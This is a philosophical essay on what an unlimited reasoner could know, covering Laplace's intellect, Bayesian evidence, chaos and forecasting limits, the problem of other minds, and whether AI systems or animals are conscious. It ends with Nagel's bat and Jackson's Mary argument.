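# What a Highly Capable Mind Can and Cannot Know About Other Minds and the Hidden Structure of the World

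## What a highly capable mind is, and why capability alone does not give knowledge

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it and what its limits are. Much of the writing on those limits concerns human failings, such as forgetting, reasoning slowly and running out of time. A mind that had as much memory and computing power as it wanted, and reasoned without error, might still not know whether a fish feels pain, what another mind of equal power will do next, or when a particular uranium atom will decay. Whether it could know these things depends partly on what the world is like and partly on what "know" means.

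### Laplace's intellect and du Bois-Reymond's reply

The best-known description of such a mind comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In an 1814 essay, translated into English as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), he imagines an intellect that knows every force in nature and where everything is at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse all of this. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past.

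Laplace drew his confidence from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759, which it did. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's, and that the only difference comes from our ignorance. This is determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and the full state of the world at one time fix its state at every later time.

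Only the last of the three conditions concerns intelligence. In the other two, Laplace assumes that the intellect already has its information, without explaining how it was obtained.

In *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, an 1872 lecture to scientists and physicians in Leipzig, the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond granted Laplace's intellect all its powers of prediction but argued that it could never know two things. One was the nature of matter and force. Physics describes how particles move and act on each other, but even a complete record of their movements would not tell us what is moving. The other was the origin of consciousness, which for him included the simplest sensation as much as the thoughts of Shakespeare.

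Du Bois-Reymond based his argument for a limit on understanding consciousness on what he called astronomical knowledge, which is knowledge of a system's parts and their motions so exact that one can calculate where each part will be at any time, past or future. He thought someone who had this knowledge of a muscle or a gland would have nothing left to ask about it, apart from what matter and force are. Someone who had it of a brain could say which atoms move when a nerve in the face hurts, but would still not understand why that motion hurts. Such an observer could fully understand a person in dreamless sleep, but not a person having even a faint dream. Du Bois-Reymond also supposed that a mind might assemble an atom-for-atom copy of Julius Caesar at the Rubicon. He expected the copy to have Caesar's sensations and memories, but held that its maker would never understand how it came to have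 them.

The argument relies heavily on what its author found inconceivable, which is an unreliable guide to what is impossible. He also conceded that his two limits might be one, since a mind that understood what matter is might see how matter can feel. He called this the simplest hypothesis but thought nobody could settle it. Still, his reply distinguishes two achievements that Laplace had treated as one: predicting every motion in a brain and understanding why the motion comes with a feeling.

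### Capable, omniscient, certain

A highly capable mind, as the term is used here, has unlimited memory and computing power but still gets its evidence through physical channels such as eyes, telescopes, thermometers, and other people's reports. An omniscient mind, by contrast, knows every truth. A highly capable mind can draw any conclusion that can be computed from the information it already has, but it cannot deduce the contents of a locked box by computation alone. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines "superintelligence" in nearly the same way, as arbitrarily high cognitive ability within the physical laws of our universe. Laplace's intellect is stipulated to have a complete inventory of the present, which a highly capable mind would have to gather through observation.

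An example from Laplace shows the difference. One of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls, and the other two hold only white. Someone is about to draw from C. If you have no reason to favor one urn over another, the probability of drawing black is one third. If you learn that A holds white balls, the probability rises to one half, and if you then learn the same about B, black is certain. A mind with unlimited computing power would also start at one third, and it could not improve on that without more information about what the urns hold.

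The "one third" is a credence, a degree of belief measured from 0 to 1. A credence is justified when it fits the believer's evidence, whatever happens next. If the ball from C comes out black, the person who gave black a credence of one third has made no mistake.

Knowledge requires more than capability. Philosophers dispute its exact definition, but most agree that you know something only if you believe it, it is true, and you aren't right by luck. Prediction differs from knowledge because it only requires getting right what someone will observe. Du Bois-Reymond described an observer of the brain who could predict everything but, he thought, would still fail to understand something. Someone can also know a system's laws perfectly and fail to predict its behavior, as happens with chaotic systems.

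Showing that a highly capable mind could not be certain of something does not show that its credence must stay near one half. Laplace noted that certainty is the top of the scale of probability, with the value 1, although a proof may put the mind in a different state from an argument that leaves a small chance of error.

### Evidence in bits

Bayesian updating, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, is the standard account of how a credence should change when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds:

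new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Evidence that is twice as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false doubles the odds of that hypothesis, and statisticians call that much evidence one bit.

A bag holds a million coins, all fair except one that has heads on both sides. You draw a coin at random and toss it repeatedly. The odds that you hold the trick coin start at 1 to 999,999. A trick coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so each head doubles the odds, which amounts to one bit of evidence. Twenty heads in a row multiply the odds by 1,048,576, making them slightly better than even. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a million therefore needs about 20 bits of evidence to become as likely as not (the base-2 logarithm of a million is 19.93).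 Seven more heads raise the probability above 99%, but a single tail at any point reduces it to zero.

Suppose instead that you know your coin was made by one of two forgers, both of whom make double-headed coins, and you want to know which one. Both forgers' coins land heads every time, so each toss has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a million tosses leave the odds unchanged. No method of analysis can identify the forger from the tosses, because the results do not depend on who made the coin.

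Capability does help somewhat. A better reasoner might weigh the coin, or see that a scratch on the rim is fifty times more probable if the first forger made it. Many human failures to learn happen this way, when people have the evidence but don't work out what it implies. A highly capable mind would extract every bit of information from its evidence and choose the most informative test to run next, but it could not extract more information than the evidence contains.

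Physical channels also lose information. Laplace imagined a report passing through twenty witnesses, each with a 9/10 probability of transmitting it faithfully. By the end, the probability that the reported event took place has fallen below one eighth. He compared the loss to light dimming as it passes through successive panes of glass. An intelligent listener at the end of the chain can calculate how much information was lost, but needs another source of information about the event to recover it.

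### Chaos and the price of a longer forecast

Laplace's intellect had exact data. Any mind that measures has approximate data, and for many systems this hardly matters: a small error in the position of Mars today gives a small error next year. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the textbook form. An initial error δ₀ grows after time t to about

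δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. A forecast that tolerates an error of Δ then lasts for about

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The logarithm makes the returns diminish. If errors double every day, instruments a million times finer extend the forecast by about 20 days. (This is the same 19.93 as with the coins, since each extra day uses up one doubling.) Another 20 days would require instruments a million times finer still. Daily doubling is a round but reasonable figure, since *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports doubling times of roughly 33 to 37 hours in AI weather models.

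According to *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025), how far ahead one can forecast depends on the model, the starting state, the simulation algorithm, the acceptable error and the accuracy of the computation. Unlimited computing power removes rounding errors but not measurement errors.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the next. Two paths that start slightly apart strike a disk's curved surface at different angles, so they leave in different directions and drift farther apart on the way to the next disk. The gap grows at least fivefold per bounce. An initial error the width of an atom therefore reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to turn a hit in the middle of a disk into a complete miss. Heninger treats an atom's width as the finest precision that quantum mechanics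 permits. That is probably too strict for something as heavy as a steel ball, but it makes little difference, since a starting error ten million times smaller would add only ten bounces.

Real weather may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. The formula holds only while errors are very small, and it assumes a single rate of growth. According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), errors in structures the size of a thunderstorm double within minutes, so the doubling time for large weather systems is only an upper limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, as quoted by Valadão and colleagues, concluded in 1969 that in some fluids with motion on many scales, forecasts have a finite range that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

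By the usual scaling for turbulence, an eddy half the size turns over in about 0.63 of the time, and errors spread from small eddies to large ones at roughly that pace. If the last step up takes a day, the one before it takes 0.63 of a day, the one before that 0.40, and so on. Even if the series went on forever, the steps would add up to only about 2.7 days. In real air the series stops at the smallest eddies, and below that scale errors do grow exponentially. But by Valadão and colleagues' estimates, they grow there by a factor of e some thirty thousand times while the largest eddies turn over once, so reducing the initial error further would extend the forecast very little.

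The limit of weather prediction is in dispute. Meteorologists have long put it at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts made by GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days, and some skill lasted to 33 days. This seriously challenges the two-week figure, with two reservations. The gain shrank to 21% when the same starting conditions went into a different model, so part of the adjustment was compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim also found the adjustments by working backwards from weather that had already happened. Their result shows that good starting conditions exist, but whether anyone could identify them beforehand is, as they say, an open question. For a highly capable mind, the answer depends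 on the evidence it has.

### What the chaos argument establishes

Heninger and Johnson use this to answer Laplace. In a chaotic system, approximate laws and data do not yield an approximately correct prediction, even if exact ones would yield an exact prediction. Some uncertainty always remains, from the finite precision of instruments, outside influences, thermal noise and quantum effects. They conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. AI Impacts, the research organisation that published their essay, illustrates this with three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, machines far outplay people at chess, and no mind could plan a pinball move past the first few bounces.

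It is often possible to predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when its particular course is unpredictable. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Lisbon on a given day in July two years from now, but anyone with the weather records can work out how many wet days the city usually has that month. A highly capable mind might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In some systems, though, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, and in others they depend on how the system started.

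The essay drew strong objections on LessWrong, an internet forum. One commenter under *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that "not omniscient" gives little support to the separate claim "not much better than humans". Another, under *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, objected that prediction is not control. Expert players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is regular, as Heninger had noted, and fast feedback can hold a chaotic plasma in place inside a fusion reactor. The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to forecast also lets a small push have a large effect, but only while somebody keeps measuring and pushing. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would rule out human planning, and that nobody knows how much regularity remains to be found.

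These objections seem right about what a mind could do. The calculation about knowledge still holds for a mind that only watches, but a mind that can act has a way around it. A player who holds the ball on a flipper knows where it will be in ten seconds because they have decided to keep it there.

### Six sources of ignorance

A mind can fail to know something for at least six reasons, and more reasoning power is a direct remedy only for the first.

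1. It may have too little computation, like a person who knows the rules of chess and still cannot find the best move.
2. It may have too little evidence, like someone who has only the tosses and wants to know which forger made the coin.
3. It may be part of what it is predicting, so that its own forecast changes the outcome.
4. It may lack the subject's point of view, and so know every movement in a brain that is in pain without ever having felt pain.
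5. It may lack the hypothesis, since no evidence can raise its credence in a possibility that it has never conceived of.
6. There may be no fact to know, which is what some physicists believe about the moment at which an atom will decay.

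## Whether others have experiences at all

The problem of other minds is how anyone can know, or at least have good reason to believe, that other people think and feel. You know about your own headache by having it, but you learn about someone else's from what she says and does, and perhaps from a brain scan. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer noticed that this is a worse difficulty than the one we have in knowing about the past. You could have seen Caesar cross the Rubicon if you had been alive then, but you could not have been someone else.

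Telepathy would not help you know whether others have experiences. If you felt your friend's headache by telepathy, it would be your headache, and you would still need a reason to think that she had one. Ayer wrote that "in this respect telepathy is no better than the telephone." The same is true of a cable joining two brains, which a highly capable mind might know how to build.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, the philosopher Anita Avramides separates a thin doubt from a thick one. The thin doubt is an everyday one, such as whether someone is angry or only tired. People settle it by asking her or getting to know her better, and a highly capable mind would settle it more often because it would notice tremors in a voice that we miss. The thick doubt is whether she feels anything at all, or whether everyone except you is an automaton that moves and talks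 as people do. Philosophers call the possibility that you are alone in this way solipsism. Hardly anyone believes it, but it is hard to say what justifies us in rejecting it. According to an earlier version of the entry, no answer has the support of a majority of philosophers.

### Analogy and the single case

John Stuart Mill gave the traditional answer in 1865. Other people have bodies like mine, and they wince and cry out. I know in my own case that feelings depend on having such a body and cause such behavior, so I conclude that other people have feelings too.

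Critics object that Mill generalises from one case, like someone who finds a violin in one suitcase and concludes that every suitcase of that make contains a violin. Ayer replied that you have thousands of cases, because all your life you have noticed your pains accompanying your winces. But those are thousands of looks into the same suitcase, so some bodies could still behave just as yours does and have no feelings.

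The philosophers Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson had a better reply. They argued that one case is enough when it establishes a cause. A cook who drops one egg on a stone floor doesn't need to drop a second to learn that stone floors break eggs. They also answered the complaint that nobody could ever check the conclusion. They argued that if the chance of confirming a conclusion strengthened an argument, the chance of refuting it would weaken the argument, and the two would cancel out.

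Hyslop later argued that the inference has to run from causes to effects, and so has to start in the brain. A certain brain state causes pain in me, and your brain is in the same state, so you are in pain. This assumes that like causes have like effects, which is much safer than Mill's assumption that like effects have like causes. Mill needs that assumption to reason from similar behavior to similar feelings, but similar effects often have different causes. A smoke alarm, for example, goes off for burnt toast as well as for a house fire.

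A highly capable mind could strengthen this argument considerably by comparing two brains cell by cell, instead of just the faces and limbs that Mill compared. If it had a brain of its own, it could also experiment on itself, blocking one kind of nerve fiber at a time and noting which changes altered the pain. But all these experiments would have the same subject. Such brain states might cause pain in anyone, or they might cause pain only in that mind. Both hypotheses predict the same results for every experiment the mind runs on its own brain, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was with the two forgers. It is reasonable to prefer the general hypothesis, since the other makes an exception of one brain for no reason. But that preference reflects how much credence each hypothesis deserves before the experiments begin, and repeating the experiments will not strengthen it.

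The argument also has to start from pain that the reasoner has felt. Colin McGinn, in *Confined Knowledge*, claims that an alien intelligence examining the organisms on earth would find nothing in their bodies to suggest that they had minds. He thinks we suspect that others have minds only because each of us experiences our own. The definition of a highly capable mind doesn't require that it feel anything. If it feels nothing, it has no experience of its own to reason from, and it may find it puzzling that humans talk about pain.

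### Minds as the best explanation

Robert Pargetter tried to justify belief in other minds without generalizing from the single case of one's own. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what their instruments record. In the same way, he argued, mental states are the best explanation of what people do. He found the rival explanations implausible, such as that God controls other people like puppets or that you are the only person whose behavior has mental causes. His argument does not require others to resemble the person making it, so it can extend to animals that behave quite unlike us. The philosopher David Chalmers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, thought it about as good a solution as we are going to get.

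Andrew Melnyk objected that behavior supports a weaker conclusion. When someone snatches her hand from a stove, something inside her has presumably registered the damage and moved the hand, but the movement doesn't show that she felt pain. You know from your own experience that burns hurt, so the argument from behavior has to rely on the argument by analogy for that premise. Melnyk thought a complete answer would need more than one approach, which seems right.

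More capability may not help here. A highly capable mind could look for puppet strings and rule them out. But du Bois-Reymond's observer, who knows the motion of every atom in a brain, can explain each wince and each word by earlier motions of atoms, without mentioning pain. The better the physical explanation gets, the less there is for feelings to explain. Pain may simply be one of those brain processes, in which case the physical explanation included it all along, but something other than behavior would have to justify identifying the two. The argument from best explanation may therefore be less persuasive to someone who knows everything about neurons than to someone who knows little about them.

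### Behavior as a criterion

Ludwig Wittgenstein and, following him, Norman Malcolm thought that the argument from analogy wrongly treats pain as something hidden behind behavior that you have to infer. On Malcolm's reading, wincing and groaning belong to what the word "pain" means. This makes them criteria of pain rather than symptoms, whose connection with pain has to be discovered from experience. Criteria don't prove that someone is in pain, because people pretend. But if you know how to use the word, see a man writhing after a fall and have no sign that he is acting, you are entitled to say that he is in pain.

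Malcolm also called it a fundamental error to think that we learn what pain is from our own case. Wittgenstein had compared the thought that someone else "has the same as I have" to the thought that it is five o'clock on the sun. The words are familiar, but nobody has explained what would make them true on the sun.

But a rule about words does not settle what anyone experiences. Our concept of itching may link it with scratching, though a body could still scratch without an itch. John McDowell, among others, argued that criteria leave this gap open. Crispin Wright accepts this and claims only that believing someone itches is reasonable as long as the criteria are met and you know of nothing against it. He admits that a form of skepticism survives. A highly capable mind would be better at spotting pretense but would gain little else, because any competent speaker already has the criteria.

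### Seeing that someone is in pain

McDowell holds that you can literally perceive, in someone's face or behavior, that he is in pain. He bases this on the premises that perception, when it goes well, puts you in touch with the world itself, and that sincere behavior expresses a feeling rather than merely accompanying it. Although a good actor can fool you, McDowell argues that when nobody is acting, you see that the person is in pain, not just behavior that an actor could also have shown you. Your ability to tell is fallible, but it can still give you knowledge when it works.

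Fred Dretske argued that you can see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger, just as you can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing its heat. This requires that Tom would not look this way to you unless he were angry. His wife may meet that condition where a stranger does not, and a highly capable mind could perhaps read everyone as well as Tom's wife reads Tom. But Dretske held that this gives you knowledge of what Tom feels without knowledge that he is a feeling being at all, which you presuppose. That is awkward, since anyone who is angry feels something. Quassim Cassam, who draws on Dretske, says that we can know both what others feel and that they have feelings.

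A defender of analogy will ask why a red face counts as evidence of anger, if not because you have noticed the connection in yourself. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry expresses doubt that perceptual accounts can answer this. But perceptual accounts may not need to answer it, if you can know something without being able to say why your evidence is good.

### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is a creature physically identical to a conscious person but with no experiences. It behaves just as that person would, including wincing at the dentist's. Philosophers disagree about whether zombies are possible, but almost none believe that any exist.

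A scan could reveal that your neighbor was an automaton with clockwork in his skull, but not that he was a zombie, because a zombie's brain is physically the same as anyone else's. Every physical observation is equally likely whether he feels things or is a zombie, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. A highly capable mind that starts with a credence of one in a million that he is a zombie will therefore end with the same credence, however long it studies him. There is good reason to start low, because the zombie hypothesis requires the same kind of brain to produce feelings in one skull and none in another, with no physical difference to account for it. The mind can therefore be confident that its neighbor feels things, but its confidence will not come from anything it found in his brain.

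McGinn imagines a link between body and mind that would let us deduce, from a complete description of a body, whether it had a mind and what kind. Knowing this link would solve both the problem of other minds and the problem of how bodies give rise to minds. McGinn thinks we will never find it, because a theory that contained it would make other minds transparent to us, and he argues that they can never be transparent.

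He does allow that God could see into every mind, so the obstacle is a limit of creatures like us. If the link exists and can be found by reasoning alone, a mind with unlimited reasoning power might find it, and our obstacle would then be a lack of reasoning power. If zombies are possible, there is no such link to find, because the same body could exist with or without a mind.

A theory based on evidence would not be an adequate substitute. Functionalism, for example, identifies a mental state with its causal role, so pain is whatever state is typically caused by damage and typically causes wincing. If functionalism is true, you can find out about other people's pain by watching them carefully. But functionalism is a theory about all minds, and Hyslop pointed out that nobody can know it is true of other people's minds without first knowing that other people have minds.

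Externalists about knowledge, among them Dretske, Alvin Goldman and Robert Nozick, think you can know what someone feels without refuting the zombie hypothesis. On their account, knowledge depends on how your belief is connected with the facts, and you don't have to be able to prove the connection. Someone with good eyesight knows there is a tree in front of her even if she can't show that she isn't dreaming. Similarly, if people's faces reliably reflect their feelings, you can know that your friend is sad. In a world of zombies, someone with exactly your evidence would believe the same thing and be wrong.

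This seems a sensible account of how we use the word "know". But it gives a highly capable mind no advantage over an observant child, and neither could tell from the evidence which of the two worlds they were in.

### Patients, newborns and octopuses

With healthy adults, the thick doubt is mostly theoretical. It becomes practical when behavior provides little evidence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors believed she was in a vegetative state and treated her as if she needed no pain relief. She did need it, and after she recovered she wrote a harrowing account of the experience. In 1994 an expert task force stated with great confidence that such patients were not conscious. Adrian Owen's research group later used brain scans to find patients with this diagnosis who could follow an instruction to imagine playing tennis.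 Hyslop's version of the analogy is useful in these cases because it takes brains into account, and a highly capable mind would presumably have noticed what Bainbridge's doctors missed.

Newborns cry, so someone who relies on criteria or perception has behavior to judge by. Comparing brains is harder, because a newborn's brain is human but not fully developed. Researchers look for signs that accompany consciousness in adults, such as the "global effect", a brain response to a break in a pattern that spans a whole series of sounds. They can't check these signs against infants' own reports. In The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots*, a researcher who has used the global effect to argue about when consciousness emerges concedes that a marker of consciousness in adults might not be one in infants.

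An octopus's nervous system is organized differently from a vertebrate's. Much of its processing takes place throughout the body, in parts that often work largely independently of one another. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) uses this to question global workspace theory, probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness. According to the theory, a mental process is conscious when its content is available across the whole system, to functions such as memory, speech and planning. Even if researchers established this for every vertebrate, they would still need a reason to apply it to an animal whose processes may never come together in one place. Schwitzgebel can't see what near-future evidence would convince someone who did not already accept the theory.

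The principle that like causes have like effects does not help determine whether an octopus has experiences, because it leaves open which similarities matter. A highly capable mind could list every difference between an octopus's nervous system and a human's, but it would still have to decide whether a difference in centralization matters. It would have very few cases to learn from in which it knew the answer independently. Pargetter's argument is more useful here because it can start from the octopus's behavior, though Melnyk's objection to it is stronger when the animal is so unlike us.

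### When a machine reports a feeling

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which is full of pain, boredom and joy. Such a model can write movingly about being sad whether or not it is. Its report of sadness has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and so does a denial if training would have produced the denial either way. The report also fails Dretske's condition, because even if a chatbot is sad, you cannot see that it is if it would have produced the same words without being sad.

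Schwitzgebel calls this the mimicry argument. It removes a reason for thinking that chatbots feel things without giving a reason for thinking that they don't. Similarly, a striped, horse-shaped animal in a zoo is usually a zebra. If you learn that the keepers care only about pleasing naive visitors, you should be less sure, because they may have painted a mule, but you still don't know that it is a mule.

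The argument also weakens as training moves away from imitation. Developers now train their models further by rewarding answers that people approve of or that prove correct, although Schwitzgebel thinks that imitation of human text still best explains the humanlike output. AlphaGo moved further from imitation, becoming a champion at the board game Go by playing against itself. If a machine learned about the world in that way and then began to complain of pain, nobody could dismiss the complaint as an imitation of human complaints.

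If a system's words don't settle much, one can examine how it works. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) listed the features that several neuroscientific theories of consciousness would each lead us to expect in a conscious system. They assumed computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness whether cells or chips carry them out. To apply global workspace theory, Long explained to Scientific American, an evaluator studies a system's architecture and information flow, looking for specialized modules that work in parallel and share their results. The team judged that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system with the listed features.

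*Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, a commentary on this approach, treats each indicator as evidence with its own likelihood ratio, which determines how far finding the indicator should move a credence. Suppose you start with a 10% credence that a machine is conscious, or odds of 1 to 9. If you think a global workspace is nine times more probable in a conscious machine than in one that isn't, finding one raises your credence to 50%. If you think engineers would build one equally often in both, your credence stays at 10%. Doctors can calibrate a test for a disease on patients whose diagnosis they have confirmed in some other way, but nobody can check the ratio for an indicator of consciousness without one set of AI systems known to be conscious and another known not to be, which we don't have.

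Another obstacle, according to Birch, is that people with different but reasonable background beliefs can take the same evidence about AI consciousness as support for opposite conclusions. For example, one person might see more fluent talk about pain as a sign of feeling, while another sees it as better imitation. The reply *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"* says that this can happen but probably isn't a large barrier in practice, and that people who handle the evidence unreasonably are a greater concern.

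McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, concludes that we should not judge whether AI is conscious. Believers hold that a machine with the right functional organization would be conscious, and skeptics hold that consciousness needs the right biology. He thinks both claim more than the evidence supports, because the evidence comes from organisms. That evidence allows cautious judgments about other animals. McClelland told SciTechDaily that testing for consciousness in prawns is hard, but far less hard than testing for it in AI.

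Schwitzgebel agrees that we don't know, and adds that before we find out, we will have built thousands or millions of AI systems whose consciousness is disputed. In support, he cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

Someone who is agnostic in this way about whether any machine could feel pain can still have credences, and can think a pocket calculator is much less likely to feel it than a system with many of the indicators. McClelland's argument works well against confident verdicts in either direction, but it has less force against rough comparisons between machines. Those comparisons also depend on which theories one takes seriously.

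A highly capable mind would at least know exactly how each machine worked and which indicators of experience it had. The mind's conclusions might depend on what kind of thing it was itself. If it were artificial and felt pain, it would know from its own case that a machine can have experiences, which no human knows. It could then easily use Hyslop's argument to infer experiences in other machines built like itself, but would find this much harder for newborns, octopuses and us. If it had learned to talk from human writing, its reports of pain would be weak evidence to us, because we would expect it to make them even if it felt nothing.

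## Whether knowing every objective fact includes what an experience is like

Even if other people and animals have experiences, an outside observer may not be able to work out what those experiences are like. In 1925 the English philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could see the structure of atoms. The archangel would know how ammonia is built and what it does to the lining of a human nose. But Broad wrote that the archangel could not predict its smell "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*).

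Broad's archangel is a highly capable mind that can also see the microscopic structure of atoms. If Broad is right, du Bois-Reymond's observer of the brain might not know what a feeling is like, let alone why it is there.

### Nagel's bat

Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) uses bats as its example because few people doubt that they, as mammals, have experiences, yet most bats find their way by sonar, which works like none of our senses. Saying that a bat has experiences means that there is something it is like for the bat to be a bat. You can imagine having webbed arms and bad eyesight and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this tells you only what it would be like for you to live like a bat. Even if you could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in your present makeup would let you imagine what the later stages would be like.

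Nagel treated a point of view as a type that many individuals can share, not as something private to one person. One person can therefore know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough. Nagel thought he had no access to the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth, and that intelligent bats might find it as hard to know what our experience is like as we find it to know theirs.

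Scientists usually understand a thing better by setting aside their own point of view. A Martian without eyes could learn what lightning is, because there is more to lightning than how it looks. Nagel argued that the same method takes scientists further from understanding experience, because the point of view they set aside is what they are trying to understand.

Nagel thought that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, could still be true. Suppose someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. He has reason to believe that the caterpillar became the butterfly, though he can't see how. We may have similar evidence that sensations are brain processes. A highly capable mind might therefore be sure that a bat's experience of an echo is a certain pattern of activity in its brain, and still not know what the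 experience is like.

A highly capable mind need not be wholly ignorant of what it is like to be a bat. Some blind people detect nearby objects by the echoes of clicks or cane taps, and Nagel allowed that someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. He also hoped for an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences to beings who cannot have them. Comparing red to the sound of a trumpet is little use to a blind person, but the structure of an experience may be easier to convey. A highly capable mind could presumably map all of that structure, such as which echoes a bat can tell apart and which it finds similar. Nagel expected that such a description would still leave something out.

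### What Mary learns when she leaves the room

Human imagination is weak, and perhaps that is all the bat shows. In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson described someone whose knowledge is as good as it could be. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world on a black-and-white television. She knows everything physical about color vision, down to which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina and how this leads someone to say that the sky is blue. One day she walks out and sees a ripe tomato. It seems obvious that she learns something. (Nature has come close to producing a Mary. The psychologist Knut Nordby was an expert on color vision who saw no colors at all.)

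The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in steps that run roughly as follows:

1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human color vision.
2. So she knows every physical fact about it.
3. After her release, she has knowledge about it that she lacked before.
4. So there were facts about it that she did not know.
5. So some facts about human color vision are not physical.

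Anyone who accepts steps 2 and 4 has to accept step 5, so a physicalist must object somewhere earlier.

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, explained that Mary's ignorance of other people's experiences is what matters. Before her release there were no facts about her own experience of red, but her neighbors had been seeing red all along. He also denied that she could have worked out what seeing red is like by making more logical inferences. If he was right, unlimited computing power would not help a highly capable mind work it out either.

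A few philosophers doubt that complete physical knowledge would give Mary every physical fact (the move from step 1 to step 2). Owen Flanagan suggested that everything may be physical even if the language of physics cannot express all of it. Lectures would then leave out some physical facts, but it is hard to say what makes those facts physical.

### Whether she gains knowledge of any fact

Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything (step 3). He thought we imagine her surprise only because we fail to imagine how much she knows. Suppose her captors try to trick her by making the first colored thing she sees a bright blue banana. Dennett expected her to notice, because she knows in detail how her nervous system should respond to yellow. But she could name the color on sight without having known beforehand what seeing it would be like. Even if she noticed the trick, she would gain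 many new beliefs about the color, such as that a clear sky looks like this.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agreed that Mary gains something when she first sees red, but denied that it is knowledge of a fact. On their view, she gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognize red. Similarly, someone who has read every book about swimming still has to get into the water to learn how to swim. If Lewis and Nemirow are right, a highly capable mind could know every fact about people who have seen red without ever having seen it.

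Earl Conee objected with the case of Martha, who can picture shades that lie between those she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it lies midway between burgundy and fire red. She now has the ability to picture it, but until she does, she does not know what it is like. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues instead that you can imagine and recognize red because you know what it is like, so pointing to these abilities leaves open whether that knowledge is knowledge of a fact.

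In Jackson's own objection, Mary once heard a lecture on skepticism about other minds. When she sees her first tomato, she thinks she now knows more about what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalizing wildly from one case. Her abilities are the same throughout, so she must be worrying about whether she has learned a fact about other people. Lewis could answer that she is wondering whether her new power of imagination represents others accurately, but that is also a question of fact.

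Conee thought that when Mary first sees red, she gains acquaintance, which is neither knowledge of a fact nor an ability. Someone can similarly know a great deal about Venice before becoming acquainted with the city. He held that experiencing a color quality is the most direct way to be aware of it, so Mary could know every fact about red in her room without being acquainted with it. Brie Gertler objected that physicalists cannot explain why having an experience is the most direct way of getting to know it.

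Most physicalists instead concede that Mary gains knowledge of a fact but deny that the fact is new to her, so they reject the move from step 3 to step 4. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although both are Venus and there is only one fact. Brian Loar held that Mary acquires a new concept of the experience of red, which is an ability to recognize that experience when she has it. This concept picks out the same brain property that she used to describe in neuroscientific terms. She could not have discovered by reasoning that the property is the same, because the new concept contains no description that she could match against her textbooks.

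Critics reply that Venus has two names because it has two properties, being visible in the morning and in the evening. If Mary's two concepts also work through two properties, one of those properties seems nonphysical, so the original problem remains. Loar answered that the experience triggers the new concept directly, without a further property. Joseph Levine doubted that triggering could explain how red is present to Mary when she thinks about it. Even if Loar was right, a highly capable mind that had never seen red could know every fact and still lack one way of knowing them.

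### Jackson's change of mind

Years later, Jackson gave up his own argument in *Postscript on Qualia*. He thought that Mary could in principle deduce what red is like from enough physical information. Seeing red leaves a trace in memory, which sustains your knowledge of what red is like when you aren't seeing it. Jackson proposed that an opinion should not go beyond what the best theory of its causes requires. Purely physical causes explain how Mary comes to know what red is like, so we should take what she learns on her release to be physical too.

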